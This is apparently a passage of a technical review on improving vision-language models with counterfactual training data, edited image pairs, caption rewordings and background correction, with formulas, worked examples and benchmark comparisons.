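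TripletCLIP and VisMin, both from 2024, scaled up training on altered captions with matching images. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CF-VLM*, generated a counterfactual for each of 8.6 million image-text pairs from the web collection CC12M. They combined the ordinary contrastive loss with two others. One compares the original caption T with its own image I and with edited images $I'_j$:

$$L_{\text{edit}} = \max\Big(0,\ \max_j S(I'_j, T) - S(I, T) + m\Big)$$

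S is similarity and m is the margin by which the original image should outscore the edited ones. If the original scores 0.30, the closest edited image scores 0.27 and m is 0.1, the loss is 0.07.

The other loss requires the original pair to score higher than an edited image with its own edited caption. This is odd because both pairs are correct. A picture of a blue strawberry matches the caption "a blue strawberry", yet the loss penalises the model for scoring that pair as highly as the original. The loss could encourage the model to prefer familiar scenes or to detect generated images. But leaving it out lowered accuracy slightly, from 59.1% to 58.0%, on ConMe, a test whose wrong captions replace an object, attribute or relation.

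The next table compares ViT-B/32 models on ConMe and two older caption-choice tests. All except the zero-shot model used CC12M.

| Training | ARO | VL-CheckList | ConMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 60.8% | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Ordinary captions | 71.2% | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| NegCLIP | 75.4% | 70.1% | 55.3% |
| TripletCLIP | 80.0% | 82.4% | 56.5% |
| CF-VLM | 89.4% | 88.4% | 59.1% |

CF-VLM beat ordinary fine-tuning by 18 points on ARO, where a model can often pick the right answer from the wording alone, but by less than 5 points on ConMe. NegCLIP's gain on ARO didn't carry over to VL-CheckList, a similar test, where it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

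Both kinds of counterfactual contributed. On ARO, which tests caption choice, CF-VLM scored 78.7% with altered captions alone and 78.3% with edited images alone. But the model was very weak at ordinary recognition, with a zero-shot accuracy of 8.8% on ImageNet, compared with 59.3% for the pretrained CLIP model in Le and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues describe both pretraining and fine-tuning on their data, so the low accuracy may come from training on too few images rather than from the counterfactual losses.

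Zhang and colleagues also left out one kind of edit at a time, which is a rare direct test of transfer. The table shows accuracy on the matching part of ConMe.

| Edit tested | Ordinary fine-tuning | CF-VLM without that kind of edit | CF-VLM with all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 55.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| Attribute | 56.4% | 58.2% | 60.4% |
| Relation | 51.2% | 53.3% | 56.6% |

Roughly two-fifths of the gain remained when training excluded the tested kind of edit. Some of this remaining gain may come from general cues in the wording of altered captions, since all three parts of ConMe use the same format. Transfer to object hallucination was weaker. On POPE, a Qwen-VL model trained with CF-VLM scored only 0.5 to 1.2 points higher than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

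Some of these gains don't require retraining the encoders. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained their linear map on swapped captions, but they left CLIP unchanged.

### Rewordings that should still match

Hard negatives teach a model that a small change makes a caption wrong, but many small changes leave it correct. If a picture's caption is "a sofa beside a lamp", then "a couch beside a lamp" is a hard positive, a slightly different caption that still matches the picture. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024), Kamath and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on hard negatives also reject harmless rewordings like this one, a problem that tests made only of hard negatives can't reveal.

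An invented example shows how a model can get worse while its test score improves.

| Caption | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "a sofa beside a lamp" (original) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "a couch beside a lamp" (still correct) | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| "a chair beside a lamp" (wrong) | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The original caption's lead over the wrong caption grows from 0.02 to 0.08, which would count as progress on an ordinary test. But the model now scores the wrong caption higher than the correct rewording, having learned to respond to any change in wording.

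The natural remedy is to train on both kinds of caption and treat the rewording as another correct answer. If $p_i$ is the similarity of image i to the rewording, the training can include the loss

$$-\ln\frac{\exp(p_i/\tau)}{\exp(p_i/\tau)+\exp(h_i/\tau)}$$

In the example, with τ = 0.01, this loss is 0.31 before fine-tuning and 1.31 after, so it would penalize the model for rejecting the rewording. The rewordings would need to be varied, because training on synonyms wouldn't necessarily teach a model that "a red cube and a blue sphere" means the same as "a blue sphere and a red cube".

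Fine-tuning on altered captions can also do broader damage. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* reports that, after training on synthetic negation captions, some models collapsed and matched queries with unrelated images.

### Teaching a generative model to respond to edits

Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, trained current generative models on pairs of images for which the same question has different correct answers. They started from 5,079 multiple-choice questions about pictures. For each question, a vision-language model chose a wrong option that a single local change to the picture could make correct, and wrote an instruction for an image editor. The editor succeeded on 4,396 pictures. After another automatic check that the answer had changed and the rest of the scene had not, 2,959 pairs remained, 2,365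 for training and 594 for testing.

The training method is distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. The student writes an answer while looking at the original picture. Both models then give their probabilities for every token of that answer, once with the original picture (A) and once with the edited one (B). One loss compares the student with the teacher on each picture. The other compares how their probabilities change between the pictures. For each possible token k, it uses

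$$r_k=\frac{p_k^A/p_k^B}{\sum_m p_m^A/p_m^B}$$

and measures how far the student's values of r are from the teacher's.

Suppose a cup is red in picture A and blue in picture B, and "red" and "blue" are the only possible answers. The teacher gives "red" a probability of 90% for A and 10% for B, so its r for "red" is 98.8%. A student that gives "red" 90% for A and 60% for B has an r of 85.7%, and a student that ignored the picture would have an r of 50%. A constant preference for "red" cancels out of r, as it does when a tester subtracts the scores of paired images.

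In the main experiment, the teacher was a slowly updated copy of the student that also received a hint about the answer. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B. The second column shows the share of test pairs for which the model answered correctly for both pictures, and the third shows the same measure for questions about something the edit didn't change.

| Training | Edited detail | Unrelated question | Seven other benchmarks |
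|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 59.9% | 77.3% |
| Distillation on original pictures | 60.6% | 66.5% | 79.8% |
| Both pictures, first loss only | 59.1% | – | 79.4% |
| Both pictures, both losses | 65.8% | 73.6% | 81.0% |

Thirteen of the 18 points gained on edited details came from distillation on the original pictures alone. The edited pictures added about 5, and only when the second loss was included. With a larger model as the teacher and no hint, ordinary distillation raised accuracy to 49.5% and the full method raised it to 55.4%. The improvement on unrelated questions suggests that the student did not merely learn to change its answer after every edit, since it would then have done badly on them.

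With the full method, the student also outscored much larger models, such as Qwen3.8 27B (57.6%) and DeepSeek-V4.1 (43.4%). But unlike the larger models, it had been trained on pairs from the same editor with the same kinds of edit. Sun and colleagues attribute the larger models' low scores to shortcuts, but this is doubtful. DeepSeek-V4.1 answered 79.6% of the questions correctly for the edited pictures and only 54.4% for the originals. Most of its failures on pairs must therefore come from the originals, perhaps because the edits had to be clearly visible while the original details could be small.

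The seven other benchmarks are a better test of transfer. On these, training on edited pictures added 1.2 points beyond ordinary distillation. On HallusionBench, which tests for hallucinations and visual illusions, the version with the larger teacher scored 68.7%, slightly below the model's score before any training (70.4%). Sun and colleagues didn't leave out one kind of edit at a time, so it's unknown how much of the gain on edited details depends on training with the same kind of edit.

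### Examples in the prompt

Some errors can be fixed without training. Wang, Wu and colleagues put 16 example pictures with questions and correct answers in the prompt, balanced where possible between ordinary and altered pictures. Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy then rose by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures but lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Smaller versions gained less.

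The examples show the model to report what is visible. They also suggest that altered pictures are common, which gives the model more reason to trust an unusual count. Vo and colleagues found that two examples helped o4-mini little, and Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute such results to having too few examples with too little variety.

A second experiment supports the view that recognising the subject causes some of the errors. Without giving the model any examples, the researchers blocked the image patches that identified the subject, such as those the model read as "peacock". This raised Qwen3-VL 32B's counting accuracy by 14.2 points, more than blocking the same number of random patches did.

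Examples can't supply a skill the model lacks. They helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. They didn't reliably help with counting plain shapes in groups of 8 to 16, where no usual answer exists, and accuracy fell for some counts. Counting accuracy on ordinary animal pictures also fell by 6 to 7 points in the two largest models. Because the examples came from the same task as the question, the main results don't show whether examples about legs would help with colours. The method is also expensive to run, since 16 or 32 pictures can take up more than 100,000 tokens.

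Good altered pictures are also hard to make. The two annotators rejected 426 of 936 candidates. They accepted about 90% of changes to colour or shape but only 36.4% of changes to the number of legs. Sun and colleagues' automatic checks accepted 58% of their candidates, but no people checked them, so some flawed pairs may have got through.

### Correcting CLIP's scores for the background

CLIP's scores can also be corrected without new weights or new pictures. Filtering the training data has to happen before pretraining, whereas the method of Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, works on a finished model. It splits CLIP's image embedding into contributions from individual patches. Patches that match one of the class names well count mostly towards an object embedding, and the others count mostly towards a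 background embedding. If s(c) is the whole image's similarity to class c and b(c) is the background's, the corrected score is

$$s(c)-\lambda\, b(c)$$

where λ sets how much of the background's score to remove. Suppose a polar bear on grass scores 0.26 for "polar bear" and 0.27 for "sheep", while the grass alone scores 0.14 and 0.20. With λ = 0.5, the corrected scores are 0.19 and 0.17, and the bear wins.

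The method then mixes the object embedding with embeddings of other scenes and averages the corrected scores, which imitates moving the object without editing a picture. The scenes can come from a photograph collection, other images in the batch or written descriptions.

On Waterbirds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 from 34.6% to between 65.7% and 79.2%, depending on the source of the scenes. The best source differed between models. For ViT-B/16, images from the batch gave 82.7% and written descriptions 67.1%. A user would therefore need labelled examples from the difficult groups to choose a good source.

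The benefit on UrbanCars was smaller but not limited to backgrounds. With written descriptions, ViT-B/16 improved from 37.2% to 48.0% when the background conflicted with the car, from 70.0% to 78.0% when the companion object did, and from 82.0% to 89.6% when neither did. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from better recognition in general. The correction also depends on how well CLIP itself divides the picture. If a patch of water matches "waterbird" well, the method may treat it as part of the bird.

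### Swapping backgrounds for classifiers

In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) automated the cutting and pasting that testers use in audits and used it to train classifiers on labeled images. For Waterbirds, they marked which squares of a coarse grid contained the bird in 287 images, about 5% of the training data. A small network learned from these markings to separate birds from backgrounds in the remaining images. Another program filled the holes left by the birds, and the classifier trained on birds pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

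Background swapping worked even when the training images contained no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. In this setting, it raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 33.4% with standard training to 92.2%. An earlier method that used exact outlines of the birds reached 79.1%. Filling each hole with the image's average colour instead of a realistic background lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

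Waterbirds suits the method unusually well because its test images are themselves birds pasted onto backgrounds. Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, is a less favourable test. Swapping raised worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 72.5% in one of the dataset's six versions but made no difference in another, where standard training already reached 89.1%.

Zero-shot CLIP did worse than standard training on the full Waterbirds set, with a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%, but beat every trained classifier on three of the six Spawrious versions. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that CLIP had seen many dogs in pretraining and had not learned to link these breeds with particular settings. The vague class names in Waterbirds probably contributed to its low accuracy there.

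Background swapping can only weaken shortcuts that lie in the background. If every corgi in the training pictures wore a red collar, the program would paste the collar along with the dog, and the classifier could still learn to recognise corgis by their collars.
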